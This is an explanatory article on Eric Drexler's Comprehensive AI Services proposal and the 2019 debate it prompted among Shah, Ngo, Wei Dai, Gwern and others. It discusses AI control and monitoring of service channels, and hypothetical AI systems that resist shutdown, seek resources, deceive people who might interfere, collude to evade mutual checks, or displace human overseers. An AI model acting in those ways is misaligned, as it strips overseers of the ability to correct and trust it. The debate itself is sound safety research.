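# The reception of Comprehensive AI Services and its missing reference implementation

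## What the 2019 report proposed

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could match and then surpass human ability at every task without any single system that can do everything. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the idea that advanced AI will be one all-purpose agent. General capability belongs to a growing collection of AI systems, each of which does a limited job, and some of which build new systems. AI safety researchers have discussed the proposal since it appeared, but there is no known public system built to its design and compared with a single agent doing the same work.

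Drexler was already known for his work on molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s and early 1990s. He wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research centre that studied large questions about humanity's prospects under the philosopher Nick Bostrom until it closed in 2024. The text began as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to debates among safety researchers. Because of this, the forty sections overlap and the terms shift, and Drexler admits in the preface that he made only a modest effort to harmonize them. He argues from published machine-learning results and engineering practice, and offers no code or experiments of his own.

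### The picture Drexler opposed

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined the dangers at length. In the version that safety researchers usually discussed, a single system rewrites itself, becomes far more capable than its makers, and acts in the world to achieve some goal. The literature calls such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. The plainer term used here is "unified agent", meaning one integrated AI system that plans and acts across many kinds of task in pursuit of a goal.

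Theorists often modelled this agent using a result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as though it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the action with the highest expected utility. This becomes a problem when the outcomes cover the whole future. Almost any goal of that kind is easier to reach for an agent that continues to exist and controls more resources, so very different goals lead agents to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence. Drexler discusses an example from the safety researcher Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer. The stated goal would not stop it from stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

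Drexler objects that this picture carries over too much from human beings. A person learns by acting and cannot copy the lessons into another head, but engineers can separate learning from acting and copy what a system has learned. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury. The scientist could still solve hard problems, so competence and learning are separable even in people, and in software the separation is routine. Each released version of an AI system can stay fixed while a central training process gathers experience from thousands of copies and prepares the next version. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with one that learned from the whole fleet.

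Drexler finds two reasons why people thought unified agents would be hard to avoid. Self-improving AI might become one whether or not anybody intended it, or such agents might be too useful for anyone to resist building. He responds to the first worry with his account of automated research and to the second with his account of services.

### Services, and the example of translation

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a long-running topic, summarize an AI service as an AI system that performs a task within bounds on its results, resources and time. They contrast it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period. The bounds matter because they give the job an end. Once a service has delivered its result, no later action could improve its performance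 on that job.

Drexler's standard example is language translation. A translation system takes in text and returns text, so he writes it as a function of type string → string. Translating any text well would require knowledge of chemistry, history, sport and human motives, perhaps more than any person has. Google's neural translation systems of 2016 already showed the beginnings of such knowledge. One of them handled twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than the model for a single pair, and its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar across languages. Its only task was still to translate the sentence it was given, and Drexler concludes that very broad knowledge is compatible with a very narrow task. Nobody had to define translation formally, because the training data, the scoring function and the limits on computation defined the task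 implicitly.

Comprehensive AI Services can include agents. A self-driving car plans and acts in the physical world, but it still provides a service if its task is to take particular passengers to a particular address. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler described agents as useful products of a technology base that is not itself an agent. His doubts were only about an agent that contains the whole technology base.

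### How automated research becomes general ability

Drexler started from the premise that advances in AI would make it possible to automate every human task, a piece at a time. People worried about superintelligence tend to accept this premise already. Since AI research and development consists of human tasks, he argued, AI would come to automate it too. As early signs, he cited papers from 2017 in which machine-learning systems found better designs for neural networks and better rules for training them. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected work of that sort to require human insight for some time.

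AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs, designing chips, testing prototypes and talking to users. None of these requires competence at everything, so different AI systems can take over different tasks, in any order. Each improved algorithm or component joins the shared set of tools and makes the next improvement easier. This is recursive improvement of the kind Good had in mind, but it happens across a whole field, and no particular system has to modify itself. Drexler calls the process "asymptotically" recursive, meaning that the human share of the work can shrink toward zero without any single moment when people stop being involved.

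Building a new AI service is also a task with a client and an end. Somebody has to interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build it, test it, monitor it and upgrade it. Once AI systems can perform those steps, the collection of services includes one that creates services. Other development services create that one, a regress Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite".

Drexler counts a collection of AI services that can produce a service for any task on request as generally intelligent, because he takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and hence to perform new tasks. We call a child intelligent for what the child can learn, even if the child can do little yet. The collection has this ability as a whole, even though none of its members has it alone. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides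 for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, summarized the argument in six short questions and answers, and then in the slogan that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI.

People have a role throughout this process, but the role varies. Drexler distinguishes participating in research, which can slow it down, from setting its objectives and monitoring its results, which people can do from outside the loop. Basic research on algorithms need not interact with the outside world, so it could run at machine speed under that kind of supervision. He expects extensive human involvement in developing applications, because they do affect the world and finding out what people want is part of making them.

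### Claims that a working system could test

Much of the case so far is conceptual, but several parts of it imply that one way of building AI should work better than another, and experiments could test those parts. The natural comparison is between a unified agent and a composed system, in which separate AI components divide up a task and exchange results.

People value AI systems for what they do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of these jobs requires every competence at once. But demands change, so there must be a way to add competences, which the service-development service provides. Drexler infers that unified agents "offer no compelling value" of their own, although he expects scientific curiosity and old ambitions to keep people interested in building them. A system composed of separate services would also have ordinary engineering advantages.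 Developers could test a vision component by itself and reuse it elsewhere, or have independently built components check one another's proposals.

Drexler thinks that one general agent would be more complex than a collection of specialists, contrary to a common intuition. An agent that improves itself must contain, in some form, everything that a fully automated research process contains. It must also fit all those functions into one autonomous system, whose goal must motivate every useful action and no harmful one.

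Part of this claim is true by definition. "Comprehensive" services include coordinating all the others behind one seamless interface, so Drexler can say that anyone who expects an agent to offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible. The definition doesn't settle feasibility, cost or quality. An experimenter could measure those by giving service-based and agent systems the same tasks and the same budget of computation or money.

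In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on the final result without fixing what its internal parts do. By 2019 this method, combined with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward), had produced systems that played Atari games, controlled simulated bodies and designed neural networks. Drexler writes that it would count against his view if end-to-end training scaled to extremely broad abilities, at a competitive development cost and with good results, because advanced AI systems might well then lack separate parts that engineers could identify and test.

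Drexler gives several reasons to doubt it. Systems of the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar games, and it was unclear what inputs, internal design and measure of success would train conversation, driving and AI research together. He was writing before foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He expected developers to get broad ability by combining focused competences, each learned in depth and in more than one setting. For example, road data will seldom include a child running after a ball, so a driving system could benefit from a model of human behaviour trained partly on playgrounds, where this is common.

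Drexler also generalizes from human organizations. Companies and laboratories use specialists to do things that no individual could. A chemical company gains little from merging the daily work of its organic chemists with that of its accountants, and the manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what either group knows. Drexler expects broadly capable AI systems to coordinate narrower ones in the same way.

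Drexler's most striking evidence is a 2017 Google translation system that contained thousands of small networks called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training the experts came to specialize in different features of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them those roles. The design increased the model's capacity more than a thousandfold with little loss of efficiency. The experts were trained together as parts of one network, so the result is better evidence for division of labour in general than for building the parts separately.

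Coordination depends on task decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks that different components can do separately and then recombining the results. Drexler's fullest example is engineering design:

- A conversational component turns the client's words and sketches into an informal concept.
- Another component turns the concept into a formal specification, going back to the client as objectives and constraints become clearer.
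- At the core, a loop generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification.
- A shared library stores what earlier projects produced, and a screening stage compares finished designs with their competitors before anyone builds them.

This is the closest he comes to a blueprint. He calls it an abstract, high-level task structure and expects real systems to divide the work more finely, since designing a circuit and designing an airframe require different methods. He notes that human engineering teams organize their work in the same general way.

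That leaves the problem of finding the right service for each task among what might be millions. Drexler's proposal borrows a device that neural networks already used widely. A network can represent an image, a sentence or a product as a vector, a long list of numbers that fixes a point in a space of many dimensions, and training can arrange the space so that similar things lie close together. A usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors q and k:

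cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 0. A value well above 0 therefore indicates a real resemblance. Drexler suggests training the representations of tasks and services together. The vector for a task would record whether it calls for vision or planning, what sort of scene it involves, what kind of output the client wants and how quickly. The system would then look up the services with the nearest vectors.

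He pictures each service as a tile that covers a region of this task space, with broader services as larger tiles. A task that falls into a gap between tiles drops to a second layer of services, which can train a new system to fill the gap. Handling such a task for the first time takes longer and uses more resources. A third layer, broader and slower still, carries out AI research.

Searching for similar vectors was already practical in 2019. One published algorithm could return a hundred near neighbours from more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor, and the Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. The idea that vectors could capture what makes a service suitable for a task was still a conjecture. Drexler says that the picture of tasks and tiles would remain useful even if some other matching method worked better.

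### Why Drexler expected services to be safer

The safety case rests first on bounded goals. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. This claim, known as the orthogonality thesis, is usually cited as a warning, but Drexler argues that, if it holds, very high intelligence can also serve small, finite goals. He concedes that a narrow goal may not stay narrow. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once pointed out to him that a machine set on playing the best possible chess could have a use for all the matter within reach. Drexler's remedy is to limit time and resources as well as the goal, and to penalize the system for what it uses. He writes that components under this pressure will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because optimizing for a task removes capacity the task doesn't need.

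An adviser optimized to bring about a result has a reason to get its advice accepted, by distortion if necessary. Developers can instead score it on the result expected if the client follows the advice. This score doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow the advice, so the adviser gains nothing from manipulation.

The next safeguard is visible channels between services. Drexler assumes that neural networks will remain hard to interpret, but engineers can still control what information each component receives and monitor what passes between components. A component cannot pass on information it does not have. Monitors can also check which services a system calls on. A system that organizes food production would call on services for cooking and delivery. If it began to consult services for synthesizing nerve poisons, a monitor could raise an alarm without understanding how any component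 works internally.

Drexler proposes using predictive models of human approval to judge what people would accept. Machine learning could derive these models from news, fiction, law, advice columns and film, which record an enormous number of actions and other people's reactions to them. Members of the public could then try to fool the models with difficult cases, which would supply further training data. The models would check plans made by other components. He thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars and perhaps intractable for tasks with wide effects on society.

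Drexler also rejects the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. In the practice he describes, the training process, the trained system and the developers are separate. Reward is a signal that the training process uses to adjust the system, and the finished system runs without receiving any. Researchers who trained one system on many Atari games had to rescale the scores from game to game and from one stage of training to the next, which suggests that the scores guided learning and did not measure anything of value to the player. Drexler grants that developers could remove this separation. His example is a learning system with internet access and the objective of increasing the flow of money into certain accounts, which it might learn to do by crashing a power grid.

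Finally, AI systems can check one another only if they do not collude. Drexler regards collusion as fragile, and easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, meet repeatedly and can observe one another. Designers can reverse each of those conditions, and often have practical reasons to do so. They can use many differently trained systems, have some propose answers and others criticize them, and run fixed copies that keep no memory between problems. A single honest critic could then expose a deception. Drexler also considers a worst case, in which isolated superintelligent systems each deduce that others like them exist and settle on a common plan. He replies that such systems would also deduce that critics unlike them were present, and would see that the plan was too risky.

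### The risks he conceded

One section of the report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". The most direct risk follows from the model itself, since a collection of services that can build anything on request can build a dangerous unified agent. Drexler expects people to build such agents unless somebody actively prevents it, because many want to and advanced services would make it easier. He hopes the world will by then have superintelligent help with security and with controlling agents, which he says would mitigate the control problem without solving it.

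Most of the other dangers come from people. Criminals and hostile states could use advanced services to do deliberate harm. Legitimate services could still destroy jobs, privacy or military stability, and both those who gain and those who lose may have a fair claim. Companies could also sell services that please their users while harming them, as makers of addictive games already did. Drexler thinks this last problem may be intractable. Competition rewards appealing messages whether or not they are true, and scoring advice by its results doesn't change what customers choose.

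Another risk arises within the model itself, because interacting services might together begin to behave like an agent with aims that nobody gave them. Drexler sees no clear line between agents and other systems, and he calls for further study of when such behaviour could emerge. He wants that study to draw on agent-centred theory, although he criticizes its dominance.

### A description and a recommendation

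Drexler says that CAIS is both a forecast and a plan, and his slides call it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He describes how AI developers in 2019 were already using partly automated tools to build separate systems for translation, face recognition and driving, and he projects that pattern forward. He also recommends that developers keep to the pattern deliberately, because it allows for diversity, competition and mutual checking among systems.

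Drexler considers it fortunate that the forecast and the recommendation overlap, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits what they already want to do. The overlap also makes the model harder to judge. What developers go on to build is evidence about the forecast, but the recommendation depends on whether systems that keep to the pattern are safe and competitive, which could be true even if the industry went another way. The report repeatedly combines the two by saying that advanced services "will (or readily could)" come before advanced agents, where only "will" predicts what people will do.

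In the afterword, Drexler says he meant the central ideas to be obvious once pointed out, and he judges from the response to his drafts that he largely succeeded. He hoped the model would eventually become part of the background assumptions about where AI was going.

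## 2019: The first readers and the dispute over performance

Much of the early discussion of CAIS centered on a summary of Drexler's 210-page report that was only a few pages long. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, posted it on LessWrong on 8 January 2019 under the report's title. He had read the report three or four times because, he later said, he had trouble understanding it. Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, added the post to its curated selection and called it the best summary and commentary then available. Another reader thanked Shah for bringing the ideas to people who did not want to read 200 pages. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on CAIS lists the post as "a very clear summary".

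Shah concentrated on the early chapters, which he considered more important for the core model, and covered the later ones on strategy only briefly. The definition of an AI service by its bounds on results, resources and time comes from his summary. Some of the later arguments depend on exactly which systems meet that definition.

Shah also added two opinions of his own in parentheses. In one, he responded to Drexler's separation of learning from acting by saying that safety researchers usually worry about a system that learns or plans while it is in use. For example, developers can train a system to learn quickly from new experience. Even a system whose parameters never change could run its own planning process if it had an external memory to work in.

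His other parenthesis began the dispute over performance.

### Integrated and modular systems

Drexler had argued that nobody would gain by putting every capability into one agent. Shah disagreed. He thought the results of deep learning showed that where researchers could train a system end to end, it worked better than one whose structure people had designed. Vision researchers, for example, once wrote their own detectors for edges and corners and passed the results to a separate classifier. By 2019 a single network trained on labelled images did the whole job better. Shah saw the same change in language processing and the beginnings of it in robotics.

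He still accepted Drexler's forecast that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. But he expected a unified agent, once somebody could build one, to do better than CAIS at most tasks.

Drexler answered by email and let Shah post edited excerpts under the summary. He wrote that people expect an agent to be more integrated and flexible than a set of services because they picture it as an opaque box and forget that the box must contain machinery. He argued that whatever integrates skills inside the box should also be able to integrate services outside it. He listed some possible mechanisms: services could exchange information as vectors that people cannot read, developers could jointly train services that often work together, and a matching system could assign tasks to services.

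Drexler also considered it a mistake to suppose that one could train a broad set of tasks as a whole "end to end". Tasks such as translation and driving have different inputs, outputs and measures of success, so a broad set contains many end-to-end relationships. He thought people made this mistake because the components of trained systems at the time formed narrow chains. A system with broad abilities would be a network, wider than it was deep, in which many chains shared components.

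Sharing components was also why Drexler thought modularity helps generality. A component that has learned one subtask well can serve in many contexts, which is a form of transfer learning, the use of learning from one task in another. He added that such a component could carry over its good behaviour as well as its skill. He expected few direct connections between competences such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning, and he attributed this to the structure of the tasks, regardless of the limits of human minds.

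Shah responded by narrowing his claim to performance on a particular task. He wrote that, given enough computation, data and model size, an opaque and well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services on any such task. He granted that the structured system would cope better with conditions unlike its training, making it more robust, more flexible and better at transfer. He guessed that people solve large problems in a structured way because human brains have too little data and capacity to do without structure. He suspected that the sparse connections between fields had the same cause, but said he did not know how to argue the point further.

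The two positions are less opposed than they look. Shah's claim is about each task taken singly:

for every task T there is a level of resources R*(T) above which an integrated system does better at T than a modular one.

Drexler's claim is about one system covering a very wide range of tasks. Both claims would be true in a world with thousands of large networks, each trained end to end on its own job and unable to do the others'. Drexler could call those networks services. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would remain specialized for bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, although he still worried that training might produce a system containing an optimizing process.

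Shah thought the main drawback of integration was a loss of safety. Drexler's monitors depend on visible channels between components and on knowing what information each component lacks. Shah argued that as developers remove the boundaries between components to gain performance, both the channels and the limits on information become harder to reason about, and malicious behaviour becomes harder to detect. A collection of services could lose these protections gradually, without anyone deciding to build a unified agent.

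A commenter, jvmncs, showed how that might happen. In jvmncs's example, a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translation system all rely on one language-modelling service. Each can send its errors back to the shared service, which adjusts its internal representation of language to suit them all. Each component is still a service with its own task, but this part of the network now trains end to end. jvmncs concluded that designs lie on a spectrum from fully modular to fully integrated. Shah broadly agreed, and expected the shared representation to become less and less readable to people. Drexler's emails had already allowed for joint training of services that often work together, so he too had accepted part of this spectrum.

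Another commenter, lemonhope, suggested a small experiment to test whether tasks overlap. It would train two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, with their internal layers connected. If one network's processing helps with the other's task, training should give the connections large weights. Small weights would support Drexler's picture of sparse links. The experiment would cost little, but it would test one premise about task structure, not which kind of system performs better. The record of deep learning supported Shah, and Drexler had an argument about the form of broad tasks, but neither had a direct comparison. Controlled comparisons using language models came mainly in 2025 and 2026.

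### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) four days after Shah's post, but wrote it before reading Shah's summary. He drew on several months of conversation with Drexler and on most of the report. He was sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system existed. He suggested that deep learning might continue to succeed wherever training data was plentiful without ever learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, but still not understand law as they do.

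Ngo objected that it is hard to make sure each service is safe if the services are very powerful, and hard to combine them into something that competes with a unified agent if they are weak. Drexler's proposal needs services that are weak enough to trust and strong enough to combine, and Ngo doubted that they exist for the hardest work.

Ngo's example of such work was writing the critique itself. Nearly the whole time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a great deal of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how several services would divide up the work of understanding one high-level idea, or how a single service that understood it would pass that understanding to a service for writing essays or one for AI safety research.

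Ngo said that advanced AI might well be modular inside. He objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, each module's role. Developers who let training determine the roles would do better, he argued, because nobody understands how the best cognitive structures work. Learned representations had already outperformed those researchers designed. Without the requirement, however, the word "service" loses its meaning. One could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be a person with open-ended goals.

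Even if developers could divide the tasks, they might not want to. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Ngo reasoned that if many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once, in one system. It would be even more efficient if that system could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, since nobody would have to train a new service. A system with both properties is close to what safety researchers had already been worrying about. Drexler's framework includes a service that creates services, but Ngo thought rapid learning within a single system did not fit naturally into the framework.

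Ngo also offered two more general reasons to expect agents. First, humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they are individuals with open-ended goals who learned by interacting freely with the world. Researchers who search for AI designs by trial and error with large amounts of computation might arrive at something similar, as evolution did. Second, people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals, so he expected researchers to be biased towards building them.

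When Ngo cross-posted the piece to LessWrong, Shah replied that Drexler starts from how technologies have developed in the past, which Shah considered stronger evidence than how evolution produced intelligence. Ngo answered that no past technology had been able to do everything people do, so the human case remained the most relevant. Shah called this a dispute over reference classes and did not pursue it, though he agreed that the evolutionary case deserved some weight. He was less persuaded by the point about bias, because the reinforcement-learning researchers he knew thought concretely about the systems they were building, and much of the history of AI, such as expert systems, had nothing to do with agents.

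The overseer was a more serious problem for CAIS, because it arises within the model itself. Even if there are many effective bounded services, something has to combine them to do new tasks, and doing this well seems to require a broad understanding of the world. Ngo calls this component an overseer, and engineers now usually call it an orchestrator. A translation service finishes its task with each sentence, so developers can easily train it to pursue nothing beyond that sentence. Complex plans take longer, so an overseer that carries them out might need arbitrarily long training episodes. If it also had goals, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself from bounded services, in which case the disagreement would again be about whether a system divided up this way can compete.

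Shah confirmed that this would be his reply. He noted that broad understanding is compatible with bounded work, which Drexler's translation example was meant to show, and he agreed with Ngo that decomposability was the crux. That agreement is valuable because it turns a dispute about the nature of intelligence into one that engineers could investigate. They could take a task of the kind Ngo described, have one system do it whole and another do it in specified parts, and compare the results and costs.

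Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how long people would stay in charge. Ngo imagined a chief executive who could no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The company would have no reason to keep that executive, and the remaining system might be given a goal like maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Shah expected executives to stay involved in nearly all important decisions. They would treat AI advice as he treated Google Maps, almost always following it but checking that the road was not closed. He thought this checking need not slow a company much if the AI adviser did most of the thinking. Ngo thought Shah was describing a board of directors ready to stop the AI system, with the system in the position of today's chief executive.

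Ngo was less sure of his last argument, that technical researchers should keep studying unified agents even if CAIS comes first. He expected somebody to build such agents eventually and thought it unwise to rely on worldwide coordination to prevent it. He also thought superintelligent services were much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a superintelligent agent, and guessed that Drexler would agree. That makes the agent the better target for research, because a modest cut to a large risk can do more good than a deep cut to a small one. For example, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine tenths removes 4.5.

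The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the two risks are independent. Shah pointed out that a world with mature services would be better able to confine or supervise an agent, so work on CAIS could also lower the larger risk. He gave something like a 5% chance that services and global coordination together would be good enough to control new agents, and called the number completely made up. By his count, one person was working on CAIS, compared with tens or hundreds working on agents.

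In his conclusion, Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced one fuzzy concept, AGI, with another, the service, which made sense for the AI of 2019 but might not for much more powerful systems. But he credited the report with forcing people to specify what they would use advanced AI for. He found CAIS more valuable as a research agenda than as a prediction, and wanted further study of AI systems composed of modular, bounded parts and of how they might be safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. A reference implementation would have been an obvious tool for such a study, although he did not ask for one.

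### Assembling an agent from services

Drexler argues in one section of his report that an unaligned superintelligent agent need not threaten the world. He reasons that superintelligent services can arrive before such agents do, and that the owners of these services can use them to strengthen the world's defences. No hostile agent would exist to interfere during this period of "unopposed preparation", and the resulting defences could constrain any agent that appears later.

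Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, questioned whether there would be a period with superintelligent services but no agents. Dai asked why nobody would assemble an agent from the available services, or use them to design one, as soon as that became possible. Agents would then arrive at almost the same time as superintelligent services, leaving little or no time to prepare. Drexler says that agents offer no compelling value, but Dai argued that some people would want them for the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready.

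Shah thought Drexler would deny that an agent could take over, since it would not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai found this hard to reconcile with the report, because if agents were no more capable than services, ordinary policing and military defence would be enough, and Drexler would not need a special section on preparing for them. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to arrive later because, unlike services, they required conceptual breakthroughs. The report does say this, but Dai could find no explanation in it of why connecting suitable services would not be enough to build an agent.

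Shah's own reason was that existing techniques all produced systems that optimized over limited periods, and it was unclear how to use them to make a system that planned over a very long one. The only concrete route he found plausible was to apply powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment, where training might find a long-term planner because only such a planner would do well there. He argued that if bounded services were combined in a straightforward way, no part of the result would optimize over the long term.

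Shah gave the example of a plan maker, which thinks for an hour about some long-term task and delivers a plan, and a plan executor, which takes a plan in progress and carries out its next step. Both are services by his definition because each has a limited job that ends. Together they could take on almost any task, which makes the pair generally intelligent, but Shah claimed that the pair would lack the instrumental goals that make unified agents dangerous.

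Dai asked what would happen if the task was to cure cancer. A one-hour limit would not prevent the planner from producing a plan that involves human extinction and deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it. But somebody in a hurry to build an agent could remove the part of the planner that makes plans intelligible to people and have it write plans directly for the executor.

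Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". The dangerous subgoals could exist, but he now placed them in the plan, one level above the services where he had previously looked for them. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, though his reasons were tentative. The subgoals appear only if somebody tells the planner to maximize an outcome, and at that level it should be easier to ask for a result in a pragmatic sense. A plan is also easier to inspect than the inside of a network. If the burden of these precautions were small enough, they might become standard practice, and people would gain little by removing them.

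The disagreement becomes clearer if one separates two lengths of time. Let τ be the time for which the planner runs, and H the period over which it counts the consequences of a plan. In the example τ is one hour, while H may be twenty years. The planner returns the plan p with the highest expected score:

p* = argmax E[U(events from now until H) | p], found within time τ.

Limiting τ stops the planner after an hour but does not change H, and a plan that scores well over twenty years may well include steps that keep the project running and stop people from ending it. The long-term optimization happens in the planner's search, and the plan preserves its result, so the executor can simply follow the next step without a long-term goal of its own. If the executor also calls the planner again whenever something unexpected happens, the two together will correct course over the years much as an agent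 would.

Shah's definition also requires bounded results, which one could read as a limit on H. That reading would exclude the dangerous planner, but it would also exclude much of what people want planners for. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI risk, thought that Drexler would refuse the task. He argued that "cure cancer" was too broad a goal for Drexler to consider safe, and that Drexler wanted people to break it into narrower ones. After rereading the report, McCluskey revised his view. He now thought Drexler seemed to allow senior decision makers a service that could do some strategic planning and was powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and presumably to restrict who could use it. Shah replied that, by his own definition, a plan maker was a service whatever goal it received.

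Shah thought Drexler would not call the joined pair an agent. The kind of agent Drexler argues against has been trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, and it will resist attempts to change that goal. The planner and executor were not trained together, and their goal depends on what somebody asks for next. This difference matters for safety because people can intervene by reading the plan or checking it against a model of what people approve of. Dai's worry remains, because whoever controls the pair can skip these checks, and the pair can then do what such an agent would do for as long as its owner allows.

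Dai finally asked whether this was an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important and said the arguments were not strong enough that everyone should accept them. He listed the chapters he thought supported Drexler. Dai went through them and found that most argued only that unified agents would not come before services, whereas unopposed preparation requires a gap between the two. The one chapter that addressed the extra difficulty of building an agent said that the agent's abilities must be integrated into a single autonomous system, but Dai still could not see why connecting a planner, an executor and the internet would be hard.

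Dai also worried about the order in which services would arrive. Some would reduce risk, such as by predicting how a new technology would disrupt society or by finding blind spots in human judgment. Shah thought that a CAIS world could simply add these to its other safety services. When Dai asked how anyone would build them with so little data on truly new situations, Shah admitted he had no detailed answer. Dai suspected that they would need high-level general reasoning, while a narrow technical problem solver would be enough to invent something dangerous, so the dangerous services would come first. Dai therefore opposed a deliberate push for CAIS, at least until people better understood which services depend on which.

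### The pressure towards agents

Dai had asked why people wouldn't build agents if they could. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which predates Drexler's report, had already argued that people would have to build them because competition would favour systems that act for themselves. The essay was a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or ignore.

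Part of the argument is about speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the slowest step limits the gain from accelerating all the others. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and automation makes everything else k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

However large k becomes, S can't exceed 1/h. Gwern gives the example of a trading algorithm whose human overseer causes half of the delay, so it can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. As the software improves, removing the overseer becomes more attractive. Something similar happened in chess contests between teams that combined people and programs. The people chose most of the moves at first, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including mouse slips.

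The other part of the argument, about intelligence, bears more directly on CAIS. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to consult outside software. This can save effort, just as a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more, since it can always choose to take no action except to report its answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the effort, but an agent with a fixed budget may lack both.

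Many of Drexler's services act, so they are not tools in Karnofsky's sense, and he allows basic AI research to run at machine speed under outside supervision. The argument about speed therefore affects CAIS mainly where people must approve each decision. Shah observed that CAIS also has an answer to the argument about intelligence, because separate services can improve each other's thinking. He still sided with Gwern because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. This was again the point on which he and Drexler differed.

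McCluskey's review of the report was more favourable. He compared CAIS to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, which had first described machines that copy themselves and later recommended factories in which no single machine could do so. CAIS likewise keeps recursive improvement but removes the "self". Nanotechnology developers had clear reasons to prefer the safer design, which had few disadvantages, but McCluskey was less certain that AI developers would have such reasons. He gave the example of curing cancer, which might take hours or months longer if people had to divide the work into subtasks and check each one than if they left it to an agent. He expected most people to accept such a delay, but it unsettled him that the choice was so close.

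McCluskey also proposed a rough test of modularity. He expected the driving software of a self-driving car to contain more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules if Drexler was right, and fewer than ten if Drexler was wrong. He searched briefly and found no clear answer. The threshold was arbitrary, and counting modules would show how engineers build cars but not whether another design would drive better. Still, the test was one of the few attempts in 2019 to put a number on the dispute. McCluskey thought CAIS was close enough to standard practice that trying it would take little work, and he wanted somebody to make the report more rigorous. He was about 50% confident that CAIS, with a normal degree of vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

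In August 2019 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which had many more readers than the technical discussions. He presented it as suggesting that superintelligence might look like a better version of the AI of the day, such as a Google Translate that could handle puns across many languages. He found this plausible and thought earlier writers had neglected it. Like Shah, he expected eventual pressure to build agents because they would be more effective, and he wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

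### Shah's view two years later

About two years after his summary, Shah reconsidered both of its parenthetical remarks in a comment. He now agreed even more strongly with the one about systems that learn or plan in use. In 2019 he had defended Drexler on a related point, after Donald Hobson objected that a system could easily find harmful ways to achieve its goal because designers cannot anticipate them all. Shah answered that, in the CAIS picture, competence requires experience. A system would have to try breaking out of its limits several times to become good at it, and training would discourage the first failed attempts.

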